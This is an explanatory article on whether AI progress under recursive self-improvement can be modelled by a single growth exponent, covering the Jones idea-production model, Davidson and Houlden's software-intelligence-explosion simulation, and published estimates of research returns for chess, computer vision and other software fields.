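# Can the growth of machine intelligence be described by a single exponent? Estimates, measurement problems and alternative models

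## What does the exponent in an intelligence-growth equation mean?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design still better ones, so that progress keeps getting faster. Many writers call this loop recursive self-improvement. Researchers have modeled it with equations borrowed from the economics of growth. In the simplest of these, a single exponent determines whether each gain in AI makes the next one come faster or slower, and many forecasts depend on an estimate of its value.

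The idea goes back to the British statistician Irving John Good, who wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that an "explosion" would clearly occur once a machine was good enough to design a better one. Later writers quote the version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where Good imagines a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Good argues that because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines than people can, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

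An intelligence explosion might not follow even if every machine builds a better one. Suppose the first successor is 10% better than its maker, the next 5% better, the next 2.5%, and so on. The line never gets more than about 21% past its starting point. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object to Good's inference on economic grounds: the explosion may not happen if ideas become harder to find, or if some other input holds up the self-improvement loop. Good's argument needs a measure of how much the speed of improvement depends on the level already reached.

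### The power law and its solutions

The usual way to put that quantity in is the equation

dA/dt = kA^p

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, A is the level of AI technology, dA/dt is its rate of growth, and k is a positive constant that scales that rate. The growth exponent p determines how strongly the rate depends on the level. If A doubles, the rate is multiplied by 2^p, so it doubles when p is 1, rises by 41% when p is one half, and stays the same when p is 0.

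Economists used equations of this kind long before anyone fitted them to AI. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord mentions Michael Kremer's 1993 study of the human population over the last million years, in which the growth rate was roughly proportional to the number of people alive. The number of people added per year was therefore roughly proportional to the square of the population, so p was about 2 over that period.

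To solve the equation, put everything with A in it on one side and integrate. For any p other than 1 this gives

A^(1−p) = A₀^(1−p) + (1−p)kt

where A₀ is the level at time zero. What happens next depends on the sign of 1−p.

When p is below 1, the right-hand side grows steadily and A grows with it, without limit but more slowly than any exponential. (At p = 1/2, for instance, A grows as the square of time, and at p = 0 it grows in a straight line.) When p is exactly 1 the formula above does not apply, and the solution is the familiar exponential, A = A₀e^(kt). When p is above 1, the factor 1−p is negative, so the right-hand side shrinks as time passes and reaches zero at a definite date. Since A is now a negative power of something heading for zero, A heads for infinity. The date is

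t\* = A₀^(1−p) / (k(p−1))

and mathematicians call it a finite-time singularity.

The growth rate, which is the speed divided by the level A, equals kA^(p−1). As A rises, the growth rate falls if p is below 1, stays constant if p is 1, and rises if p is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues call the last case self-sustaining acceleration, provided that outside inputs such as staff and chips stay fixed. In a power law, this kind of acceleration always leads to a singularity, but equations of other forms can produce it without one.

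At p = 1.1, each doubling of A takes about 7% less time than the one before it. The doubling times add up to a finite total, just as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on never exceeds 2, so A can double infinitely often before a fixed date. At p = 0.9, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, and the total time has no bound.

An example with k = 1 and A₀ = 1 shows how much hangs on a small difference in the exponent.

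| Time | A when p = 0.9 | A when p = 1.0 | A when p = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 613 | about 8,100 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 22,000 | infinite |

At time 1 the three curves lie within about 10% of each other, so measurements of A with an error of that size could not tell them apart. By time 5 the highest is almost 18 times the lowest. By time 10 one curve has risen about a thousandfold and another has no finite value. Estimating the exponent as 1.0 ± 0.1 would be a very good result in most of economics, but that range is consistent with every number in the table.

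The date of the singularity is just as sensitive to the exponent. In this example t\* = 1/(p−1), so the singularity comes at time 5 if p is 1.2, time 10 if p is 1.1, and time 20 if p is 1.05. As p falls towards 1, t\* grows without limit.

### Getting the exponent from the Jones model

Nothing in the power law explains why p should be one number and not another. Most recent work derives it from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). In many growth models of the time, a larger research effort made the economy grow permanently faster. Jones found that the record of the industrialised countries did not fit, and proposed a modified version:

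dA/dt = δR^λ A^(1−β)

A now stands for technology in general, R is research input (in Jones's setting, the number of researchers), and δ is a constant for how productive research is.

The crowding parameter λ measures how much faster progress goes when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, it raises the rate by only 41%, because some researchers duplicate each other's work or spend time coordinating. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect.

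The difficulty parameter β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology improves. The growth rate is δR^λ A^(−β), so with the same research effort, each doubling of technology halves the growth rate if β is 1 and cuts it by 29% if β is 0.5. Economists call this effect "fishing out", as in fishing out a pond. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out in *Estimating Idea Production* that Paul Romer's earlier model is the special case where β is 0 and λ is 1, meaning that ideas don't get harder to find and adding researchers doesn't make each one less productive.

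If the number of researchers is constant, the only A left on the right-hand side has the exponent 1−β, which is less than 1 when β is positive. So a fixed human workforce cannot sustain even exponential growth, let alone an explosion. In Jones's account, technology has kept growing because the number of researchers has, and technology's long-run growth rate depends on the population's growth rate.

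AI changes this because better technology can enlarge the workforce directly. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, describes the loop in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*: once AI can do all of AI research, better algorithms let the same stock of chips run more AI researchers, who then find better algorithms. To write this down, let A be software efficiency, which is high when an AI needs little computing power to reach a given level of performance. Let C be the computing power available for running AI researchers. The amount of AI labour is then the product of the two:

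R = C × A

If software efficiency doubles, the same chips do twice the research work. Putting this into the Jones equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With the stock of hardware fixed, δC^λ is just a constant. Call it k, and the equation is the power law again, with

p = 1 + λ − β

The fishing-out effect lowers the exponent p by β, and the growing AI workforce raises it by λ. The exponent is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β. Forecasters call this case a software intelligence explosion because better software alone drives the growth. The quantity of hardware, C, affects k but not p. Doubling a laboratory's chips would therefore speed up progress from the start and bring any singularity sooner, but it could not turn a slowdown into an acceleration.

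Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a numerical example of the same contest in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double software efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the second needs six, which two researchers write in three months. The third needs 18, which take four researchers four and a half months, so progress slows. If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes a month and a half and the third a little over a month. The doublings keep getting faster, and in the model software efficiency becomes infinite eight months after the start.

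Ideas get harder to find in both scenarios. In the first, the work needed for a doubling triples while the workforce doubles, which corresponds to a power-law exponent of about 0.42. In the second, the workforce grows faster than the work needed, and the exponent is about 1.42.

This assumes that AI does all the research. If humans still did half of it, and total research input were the sum of human and AI effort, a 1% rise in software efficiency would raise that input by only 0.5%. This would halve the contribution of λ and lower p accordingly.

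The last calculation used an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another while other inputs stay the same. For a power law, the elasticity equals the exponent, so when A rises by 1%, the speed of progress rises by about p%. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, a 1% rise in software efficiency raises the speed by 0.5% directly (1−β) and by a further 0.7% through the larger AI workforce, which makes p equal to 1.2. Cunningham and colleagues add up the effects in the same way, but they do not assume that the elasticities stay constant. A power law adds that assumption, which makes it possible to extrapolate from one moment to the whole future.

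### Why p and r are different numbers

Much of the literature reports a different figure, the returns to research, written r. Here r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done on AI software would make the software four times as efficient.

In the Jones model, r equals λ/β. To see why, suppose that research input grows at a steady rate. Technology, A, then settles into steady growth too. Its growth rate stays constant only if the effect of rising input offsets the effect of rising difficulty, which means that λ times the growth rate of input must equal β times the growth rate of A. Technology therefore grows λ/β times as fast as research input. When growth is steady, cumulative input grows at the same rate as input itself, so each doubling of cumulative input brings λ/β doublings of A.

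Since p − 1 is λ − β, a line of algebra connects the two numbers:

p − 1 = λ − β = β(λ/β − 1) = β(r − 1)

Because β is positive, p is above 1 when r is above 1, below 1 when r is below 1, and equal to 1 when r equals 1. Researchers can therefore study the question before any AI does its own research. If the r of the human era carried over, it would already show whether p for the loop is above or below 1.

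It would not show how fast things speed up or slow down. For that one needs β as well, as four made-up cases show.

| r | λ | β | p | Each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.43 | 0.57 | 35% longer |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 9% longer |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 21% shorter |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 7% shorter |

The last two rows have the same r, but if k and A₀ are both 1, the singularity comes at time 3 in one and at time 10 in the other. Severe crowding weakens the feedback, and for r to stay the same, β must also be smaller. The two forces then nearly cancel, so p stays close to 1.

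The first row is Eth and Davidson's example of a fizzle. Their doubling times leave out the stepping-on-toes effect, which amounts to setting λ to 1, so r alone determines the pace. The first doubling takes one month, and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Together, the five doublings still produce a thirtyfold improvement in about 300 days. An exponent below 1 means that progress slows from its initial speed, which might be very high.

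Estimates of λ from real data can be well below 1. Erdil and colleagues fitted the Jones equation to Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured output as the fall in computing power needed for a given strength of play, and research input as the number of test runs the developers completed each day. The fit gave 0.392 for λ and 0.476 for β, so r is about 0.82. If a program with those parameters did all its own research, p would be about 0.92 and each doubling would take 6% longer than the last. Calculating from r alone and assuming no crowding would give 16%.

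The notation is easy to confuse because Ord uses r for the exponent called p here, while Erdil and colleagues and Eth and Davidson use it for λ/β. An r of 0.7 means a p of 0.7 in Ord's notation but, with no crowding, a p of 0.57 in Eth and Davidson's.

### Efficiency is not capability

The step from the Jones model to the power law worked because A was software efficiency, which has a natural unit. We can compare efficiency in two years by dividing the computing power needed to reach a fixed performance in one year by the computing power needed in the other. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

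That example concerns the efficiency of training a model. The number of AI researchers that can run on a given set of chips depends on how efficiently a model runs after training. Training efficiency and runtime efficiency tend to improve together, but Eth and Davidson caution that some of the best data on software progress measure training efficiency, while runtime efficiency is the relevant quantity for the feedback loop.

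Capability, as distinct from efficiency, is what an AI system can do at all, however much computing power it uses. Eth and Davidson illustrate the difference with two OpenAI releases. GPT-3.5 Turbo did mostly what GPT-3.5 had done, but faster and more cheaply, which is a gain in efficiency. GPT-4 gained in capability because it could do things that GPT-3.5 could not. In practice the two overlap, because a developer who finds a way to train models with half the computing power can use the same amount as before to train a larger model, which is usually more capable. But some gains in capability have little to do with efficiency, and Eth and Davidson think that new capabilities have added far more to AI's usefulness than reductions in the cost of existing ones.

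The equation includes capability by a convention: an improvement counts as one doubling of software if it raises the AI's total cognitive output by as much as a doubling of efficiency would. To apply this convention, somebody has to judge how many copies of the old model one copy of the new model is worth, and for some tasks no number of copies might be enough.

Ord concludes that a model in which A is efficiency describes an "efficiency explosion", or more exactly a labour explosion, and not an intelligence explosion. In this model, AIs of a given ability can do more and more research work, whereas Good described machines that become cleverer. Ord suggests that the model may still give a rough lower bound on the growth of intelligence, since AI researchers who could raise their successors' intelligence would presumably do so whenever it helped more than saving computing power. The argument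 is reasonable, but it doesn't provide an equation for that growth. The exponent in p = 1 + λ − β describes software efficiency, and applying it to intelligence requires a further assumption.

### How modellers read the singularity

When p is above 1, the equation has A going to infinity at t\*. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this would really happen. Researchers generally expect the equation to stop matching reality before then. Ord compares this with physics, where a singularity usefully shows where a model must fail and some effect missing from it must take over. Eth and Davidson likewise expect physical limits to bring r down eventually, if nothing else slows progress first.

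Exponential growth has the same weakness in a milder form. An exponential curve describes the growth of bacteria in a dish well until about the point when they run short of food. A hyperbola, the curve that a power law with p above 1 produces, could be useful in the same way. In the example with p at 1.1, if A could never exceed a million times its starting level, its true path would have to fall below the curve before about time 7.5, when the curve reaches that limit. The infinity at time 10 would therefore not matter. By time 6, however, A would already have risen almost 10,000-fold, and the equation might have tracked most of that rise.

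Published singularity dates should be read the same way. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates a case in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity, where output becomes infinite, within six years. Even if infinite output is impossible, the result implies that, on those assumptions, growth would keep accelerating until some limit outside the model stopped it, which would have to happen in less than six years.

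## What can a forecast built on one exponent tell us?

In a model with a single exponent, whether progress speeds up or slows down depends only on whether the returns to research, r, are above or below 1, however the AIs find their improvements. Someone who expects a slowdown has to argue either that r is below 1 or that the loop doesn't work as the equation describes, and evidence can bear on both claims.

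Because r has no units, researchers can also compare its value for a chess program with its value for image recognition or for a field outside computing. Davidson and Houlden (2025) use such a comparison in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They expect returns in software to diminish faster as it matures, because returns in most other fields already do.

But we can't tell from a threshold how fast progress would become or how long it would last. Eth and Davidson had argued that the feedback from AI research could outweigh diminishing returns, but didn't estimate how large the effect would be. Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate it with a short simulation. They forecast about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress three or more years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress ten or more.

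### How the simulation runs

The simulation starts on the day an AI company deploys AI that can do all of its AI research. Davidson and Houlden define this as AI that replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which multiplies research labour by 900. The company's computing power stays fixed from that day on. The simulation moves forward one doubling of software at a time and counts better capability as extra copies of the AI.

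1. Set the length of the first doubling. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speed-up makes the first doubling last about 11 days.
2. Double the software and move the clock forward by that amount.
3. Multiply the doubling time by 2^(c(1/r − 1)) to get the length of the next doubling.
4. Lower r by a fixed amount and go back to step 2.

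The quantity c is the crowding parameter λ multiplied by the share of software progress that comes from labour rather than computing power for experiments. (Davidson and Houlden call it p, but it is not the growth exponent.) Their median values are 0.6 for λ and 0.5 for the share, so c is 0.3. If r is 1.2, the multiplier in step 3 is 2^(−0.05), and the second doubling takes about 3% less time than the first. The power law's growth exponent at that moment is 1.05.

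Davidson and Houlden convert software doublings into years of AI progress by attributing half of recent progress to software and half to computing power. Only software improves in the simulation, so two years' worth of software progress equals one year of overall AI progress.

### Where the inputs come from

The first input is the initial speed-up, which is how much faster software improves once the AI researchers start work. It is far smaller than 900 because the new researchers get in each other's way and have no more chips for experiments than the old ones had. With the median values above, having 30 times as many researchers raises the pace by a factor of 2.8. Making each one think 30 times as fast raises it by a further factor of 5.5, which is larger because faster thinking causes no crowding. Multiplied together, the two factors give an initial speed-up of about 15.

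Other methods gave different estimates of how much faster software would improve. When interviewers asked five AI researchers directly for the overall gain, their answers implied about 10 times as fast. When asked about each source of gain separately, the same researchers gave answers that implied 28 times. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, drew on researchers' guesses about how much they would slow down with a tenth of the computing power, and those guesses led to an estimate of 21 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems may already have made the easy improvements by then.

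The second input is r. Davidson and Houlden start from a measurement in computer vision, adjust it several times using their judgement, and arrive at a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

The third is the distance to what they call the effective limits of software. No algorithm can get an expert's performance out of a pocket calculator, so improvement must eventually stop. They measure the distance in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and estimate it in two stages. If one treats the brain as a computer, a human lifetime of learning takes roughly 10^24 arithmetic operations. Training the first AI that can do all AI research might take 10^28, which leaves about four orders of magnitude to gain before AI learns as efficiently as people do. Allowing for uncertainty, they estimate this gap at two to six orders of magnitude.

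In the second stage, Davidson and Houlden estimate how far human learning is from the best possible. They list ways an artificial learner could do better and guess a factor for each, including 10 to 100,000 for training on much more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, 3 to 300 for better data, and 3 to 10 for copies that share their thoughts without using language. The low guesses multiply to about four orders of magnitude and the high ones to 14. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the two stages gives a range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency, has lately grown about tenfold a year, so they count each order of magnitude as one year of AI progress.

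Even this small model therefore requires more than an exponent. The user has to supply r, c, the speed-up and the distance to the limits. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.15 to 0.6 for c. The user must also accept the three-month doubling time and the even split between software and computing power.

### What happens as the limits come near

Without step 4, any r above 1 would lead to a finite-time singularity. Davidson and Houlden prevent this by lowering r a little after each doubling, so that it reaches zero exactly at the limit. As r approaches zero, 1/r grows without bound, so each doubling takes far longer than the last.

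This rule determines how long the acceleration lasts. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after one sixth of the distance to the limits. If the limits are 11 orders of magnitude away, progress speeds up for a little under two orders of magnitude and slows down for the remaining nine. If r starts at 3.6, progress speeds up for 72% of the distance.

The next table shows what the rule prevents. It keeps r constant, removes the limits, and uses the median values for everything else.

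| r | Growth exponent p | Each doubling, compared with the last | AI progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.55 | 37% longer | about 1 year |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | the same | 4 years |
| 1.2 | 1.05 | 3% shorter | infinite after 11 months |
| 3.6 | 1.22 | 14% shorter | infinite in under 3 months |

With the limits put back and r starting at 1.2, the first year brings roughly four years of progress, about what a steady eightfold speed would give. At its fastest, software improves no more than about a third faster than it did on the first day, so in the median case nearly all of the extra speed comes from the initial jump rather than the feedback loop.

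Davidson and Houlden assume for convenience that r falls in a straight line, and they acknowledge that this could be too aggressive or too conservative. In a discussion of the paper, Davidson gave a reason to suspect it is too aggressive. If r started at 4 and the limits were 15 orders of magnitude away, r might drop below 1 after only a few orders of magnitude, while the straight-line assumption would keep it above 1 for more than 11.

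### One value or a range of values

The table shows that outcomes change enormously over the range of r that Davidson and Houlden consider possible. A forecast that uses one value for each input leaves out this variation because it produces only one path. With the medians, that path is the one described above, a sudden eightfold speed-up followed by a slight further acceleration and then a long slowdown.

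They therefore use a Monte Carlo simulation, running the program many times with randomly drawn inputs and counting how often each outcome occurs. Three of the four inputs have log-uniform distributions, in which ranges that span the same ratio are equally likely. The speed-up, for example, has a one-in-four chance of falling in each of the ranges 2 to 4, 4 to 8, 8 to 16 and 16 to 32. The fourth input, the distance to the limits, has a uniform distribution. Since it is measured in orders of magnitude, which are already logarithms, the efficiency gain itself is also log-uniform.

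A log-uniform distribution is sensible for a quantity known only to within some factor, but the choice affects the result. For r between 0.4 and 3.6, the log-uniform distribution gives a 58% chance that r is above 1, while a uniform distribution over the same interval would give 81% on the same evidence. Both distributions also assign zero probability to values outside the chosen range, which excludes an r of 0.3 or a limit 20 orders of magnitude away.

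Both r and c depend on λ, but Davidson and Houlden draw them independently because most of the evidence is about r. If r is known to be 2 and c turns out to be high, the difficulty parameter β must also be high. Drawing c and β independently would ignore this constraint.

### What drives the results

In 57% of the runs, at least three years of AI progress took place within one year, and in 41% it took place within four months. For ten years of progress, the figures were 18% and 12%. Davidson and Houlden advise readers to take no more than one significant figure seriously.

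The three-year result depends on both r and the initial speed-up, and somewhat more on r. If r stays at exactly 1, progress keeps its initial pace. Three years of AI progress equal six years of software progress, so the speed-up must then be at least 6, which has a 60% chance under the chosen distribution. If r is well above 1, a smaller speed-up is enough, because three years of progress include many doublings, each taking less time than the last. If r is well below 1, progress may slow too soon even with a large initial speed-up. We should expect a probability a little above one half even before running the program, because the median speed-up of 8 is a little above 6 and the median r of 1.2 is a little above 1. Moving either median below its threshold would be enough to make the three-year result less likely than not.

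Fitting ten years of progress into one would require a speed-up of 20 at a steady pace, so here r and the limits matter most. One reader tested this by switching off parts of the simulation, and Davidson agreed with the analysis. With no limits, the chance of ten years in one was about 60%, close to the chance that r is above 1. With r set to 3.6 and the limits left in place, it was again about 60%, which is the chance that the limits are more than ten years away. Keeping r constant until software hits the limit gave 33%, or roughly 60% of 60%. Letting r decline gradually, by a rule that nobody has measured, removed almost half of that and left 18%.

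Davidson and Houlden also conclude that progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been, might be more than ten times as fast, but won't be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works. The last conclusion follows directly from one of their inputs, because 30 years of progress would need 30 orders of magnitude and their range stops at 16.

### The dispute over precision

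When the paper came out, a reader objected on an online forum that the model was far more detailed than anyone's knowledge of its inputs. Davidson and Houlden had guessed that fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm might be worth a factor of 3 to 30. The reader asked why the factor could not be 300 or three million, since known physical limits barely constrain it. The reader also pointed out that much of the estimate of the initial speed-up came from guesses by five laboratory employees. The reader thought that people who had never studied the paper's 40 pages were likely to mistake its equations and simulations for evidence.

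Davidson replied that the model was only four lines of code, and that the paper was long because it estimated each input in several ways. Davidson argued that writing the assumptions down as mathematics lets other people see what their own guesses imply, and that leaving out the simulation would have made the forecast worse and harder to check. But Davidson conceded that the factor of 3 to 30, a catch-all for improvements nobody had listed, was especially poorly grounded, and that the true uncertainty about the limits was probably wider than the paper allowed. Davidson removed the word "exactly" from the paper's description of its aim and added warnings about guesswork.

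The critic's example is a serious problem for the ten-year figure but not for the three-year figure. After another reader questioned the cap on the limits, Davidson raised the upper estimate of the distance between human learning and the limits from 10 orders of magnitude to 16 and reran the simulation. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points from under 20%, so a single guess can raise it by half. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, but that figure has a different weak point, the survey answers behind the speed-up.

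Davidson's defence is strongest on transparency. A reader can trace both headline numbers back to a few choices with a pocket calculator, which few AI forecasts allow. But this transparency doesn't make the guesses behind the numbers more accurate. The 57% is best read as following from a set of opinions about r, the speed-up and the limits, and someone with other opinions should expect a different number.

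### A longer timeline

The forecast starts from the point when AI can already do all of AI research, so every probability in it is conditional on reaching that point. The model contains nothing that could be used to estimate when that will be. People who study the subject disagree most visibly about that date. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind and the chess study's lead author, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

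Erdil said the main disagreement was over how much to believe in a "software-only singularity", a phrase that the published transcript links to Davidson and Houlden's paper. In this scenario, the loop runs for many orders of magnitude and delivers something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil considered the evidence too weak for high confidence and put the chance of this happening within three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

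Erdil's figure is close to the paper's 20%, but the two are probabilities of different events. Davidson and Houlden give 12% for ten years of progress in four months and 18% for ten years in twelve, so their figure for six months must lie in between. Their figures assume that full automation has already happened, while Erdil's includes the chance that it doesn't happen in time. Taken literally, Erdil is therefore no more sceptical than Davidson and Houlden about a feedback loop of this strength, and may be less so. Kokotajlo's view is much further from theirs. By Davidson and Houlden's own rough comparison, their model gives only about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median scenario in *AI 2027*, in which about six years of AI progress happen in eight months.

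Erdil had earlier been more doubtful. Davidson and Houlden cite a 2025 essay by Erdil and Matthew Barnett that questioned whether a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, a small change in r can separate the two positions. If limits were 11 orders of magnitude away and r started at 1.1 instead of 1.2, acceleration would end after one order of magnitude. Software would keep improving after that, but more and more slowly. The range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r suggests that the data are far too imprecise to distinguish 1.1 from 1.2.

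## How is the exponent estimated, and what values have been found?

No AI system has yet done all of its own research, so nobody has directly measured the growth exponent p for a system that does. Researchers estimate the returns to research, r, from periods when people did the work, and use the rule that p is above 1 exactly when r is. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares the published estimates of r for software, whose central values fall on both sides of 1, from about 0.8 to 4.

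### Dividing one growth rate by another

The quickest method needs only two numbers, the growth rate of software efficiency and the growth rate of research input. It follows from the Jones model, in which technology grows at the rate

g_A = δR^λ A^(−β)

Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives

d(ln g_A)/dt = λg_R − βg_A

where g_R is the growth rate of research input. When technology grows steadily, the left-hand side is zero, which gives the relation described earlier:

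r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

The constant δ has dropped out, and we don't need to know λ or β separately.

Economists made this kind of calculation for the wider economy before anyone tried it on software. The best-known example, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, measured research input in the United States as spending on intellectual property divided by researchers' wages, which gives a rough count of researchers. Between 1948 and 2014, research input grew by 5.15% a year, while total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, grew by 1.41%. Erdil and colleagues divide the second figure by the first and get 0.27. Bloom and colleagues used a closely related method and got 0.32, which means that research effort had to double about three times for productivity to double once.

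The method assumes steady growth. If efficiency in a new field is growing faster than λg_R/β, the differentiated equation implies that its growth rate will fall towards that level, but this can take many years. Dividing the two growth rates before then overestimates r.

### Fitting the whole equation

With a long enough record, researchers can drop the assumption of steady growth and fit the Jones equation itself. Erdil and colleagues did this in 2024, in the first systematic attempt to estimate r for software. Integrating the equation between two dates gives

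A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = βδ ∫ R^λ dt

so the quantity A^β rises in proportion to the research done between the dates, adjusted for crowding. Real progress is irregular, so they add a random term. For any trial values of λ and β, they can then calculate how probable each observed improvement would have been, given the research that went into it. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the likelihood of the whole record, and a computer searches for the values that make it highest.

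Their best data came from the chess program Stockfish. They had 255 measurements of its playing strength between 2013 and 2024, along with the daily number of test runs. Playing strength is measured on a rating scale in Elo points, and the Stockfish project publishes a formula for how many points a faster computer adds. By that formula, a gain of 99 points counts as one doubling of efficiency. Efficiency jumped in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network that evaluates positions, so the random term had to allow for sudden jumps.

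Erdil and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in the fitted r of 0.83 by refitting the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, which gave a standard error of 0.15. Tadepalli converts this into a 95% interval of 0.53 to 1.12. If the errors follow a normal distribution, there is roughly a 12% chance that r for chess is above 1.

The growth-rate ratio would have given a much higher estimate. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so the ratio is 2.4, almost three times the fitted value of 0.83 and above 1 rather than below it. Judging by the fitted parameters, the difference arises because Stockfish was probably still slowing down from a fast start for most of the 11-year record. With an r of 0.83 and tests growing by 23% a year, efficiency would eventually grow by about 19% a year. But the gap between the actual growth rate and this steady rate closes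 at roughly λg_R, or 9% a year, so it takes nearly eight years to halve.

Fitting the equation also lets researchers check whether their measure of research input is related to progress. If λ were zero, efficiency would improve at the same pace however many tests the developers ran. Erdil and colleagues rejected that hypothesis for chess (p = 0.004, meaning chance would rarely produce such a result if λ were zero). When they held back the last fifth of the data, a model that used the test counts predicted it slightly better than one that ignored them.

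The same check failed on Bloom and colleagues' data. The refit gave an r of 0.25, close to the original 0.32, but couldn't rule out a λ of zero. On this evidence alone, the growing number of American researchers might have had no effect on productivity. Hardly anyone believes that, but the low r for the US economy therefore depends on assuming that research input matters.

The two series rise almost together, with a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that this leaves 67 years of data with about as much information as three independent observations, so many combinations of λ and β fit equally well. The ratio λ/β can still be estimated fairly precisely. Its standard error here was 0.06 once they assumed that λ was positive. In the extreme case where research input and technology both grow exponentially, the data contain no information about λ or β beyond their ratio.

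### Fields with a single data point

For most kinds of software, much less data is available than for chess. The only estimate is of average efficiency growth over a decade or so. One average can't determine λ, β, δ and the size of the random term all at once.

For these cases Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian inference. They began with a prior, a probability distribution that describes beliefs about the parameters before seeing the data, and then gave more weight to the combinations of parameter values that predicted the observed growth well. They chose a deliberately vague prior, with a median for r of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.027 to 37.5, but they treated steady growth in both research input and efficiency as the typical case.

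They applied this to computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error), SAT solvers (programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true) and linear programming (a technique for finding the best plan under linear constraints). They measured research input by the number of different authors with papers on each subject in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications.

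In computer vision, a single observation narrowed the 90% interval for r to between 0.82 and 2.42, with a median of 1.44. The growth-rate ratio for the same data is 1.45. The two methods also nearly agree in reinforcement learning, at 1.58 and 1.66. One would expect this agreement from a prior that favours steady growth. In these two fields, the Bayesian calculation mostly adds a margin of error to the simple ratio, but in linear programming it lowers the estimate from 1.51 to 1.08.

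A field can have a high r without fast progress, because r depends on how much progress the field makes for each increase in effort. Efficiency doubled every nine months in computer vision but took more than six years to double in linear programming. Yet their growth-rate ratios are almost the same, because the number of authors nearly doubled every year in vision and grew by about 7.5% a year in linear programming.

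SAT solvers have the highest estimate of the four, with a median of 3.54, and the only 90% interval entirely above 1. But nobody had measured their efficiency as a single trend, so Erdil and colleagues assumed that the algorithms improved at the rate of Moore's law, doubling in efficiency every two years. They chose that rate because another group had concluded that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

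Chess therefore points to a value a little below 1, and the other four fields point to values above 1. In Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the 2024 results, the researchers gave more weight to chess because its data were the best. They still thought it very plausible that returns in software exceed 1, but they didn't consider this strong evidence that software alone could drive an explosion. In their Forethought report, Eth and Davidson gave more weight to computer vision because it is closer to frontier AI.

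Both choices are defensible, and they lead to opposite forecasts. A precise estimate for a chess program helps little if improving chess programs is unlike improving language models. The estimate for computer vision is more relevant, but its interval includes both a clear slowdown and a strong acceleration.

### Estimates for AI research

When Eth and Davidson wrote in March 2025, nobody had published an estimate of r for language models. They reused the five medians from the 2024 work and added a broader comparison. A survey of algorithms of all kinds had found a median efficiency gain of 28% a year on large problems. Between 1970 and 2014, the number of US programming jobs grew about twelvefold and the number of computer science degrees grew 20- to 25-fold, which is roughly 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4. Eth and Davidson advise readers to be especially skeptical of this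 figure.

They then raised their estimate to account for two kinds of progress that the data mostly leave out. The first is improvements that multiply the gains from better training, such as fine-tuning a finished model or making it run faster. They thought these might up to double r. The second is new capabilities, which they thought could plausibly double r again. Their best guess for r was 1 to 4, which they lowered to 0.5 to 2 if the stock of hardware stays fixed.

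Eth and Davidson set their range by judgement rather than by formula. Applying both adjustments in full to computer vision's 1.4 would give 5.6, so they must have discounted something. The lower end of the range is close to the measured values for chess, vision and linear programming. The upper end requires accepting either the rough comparison with programming jobs or a large allowance for capability.

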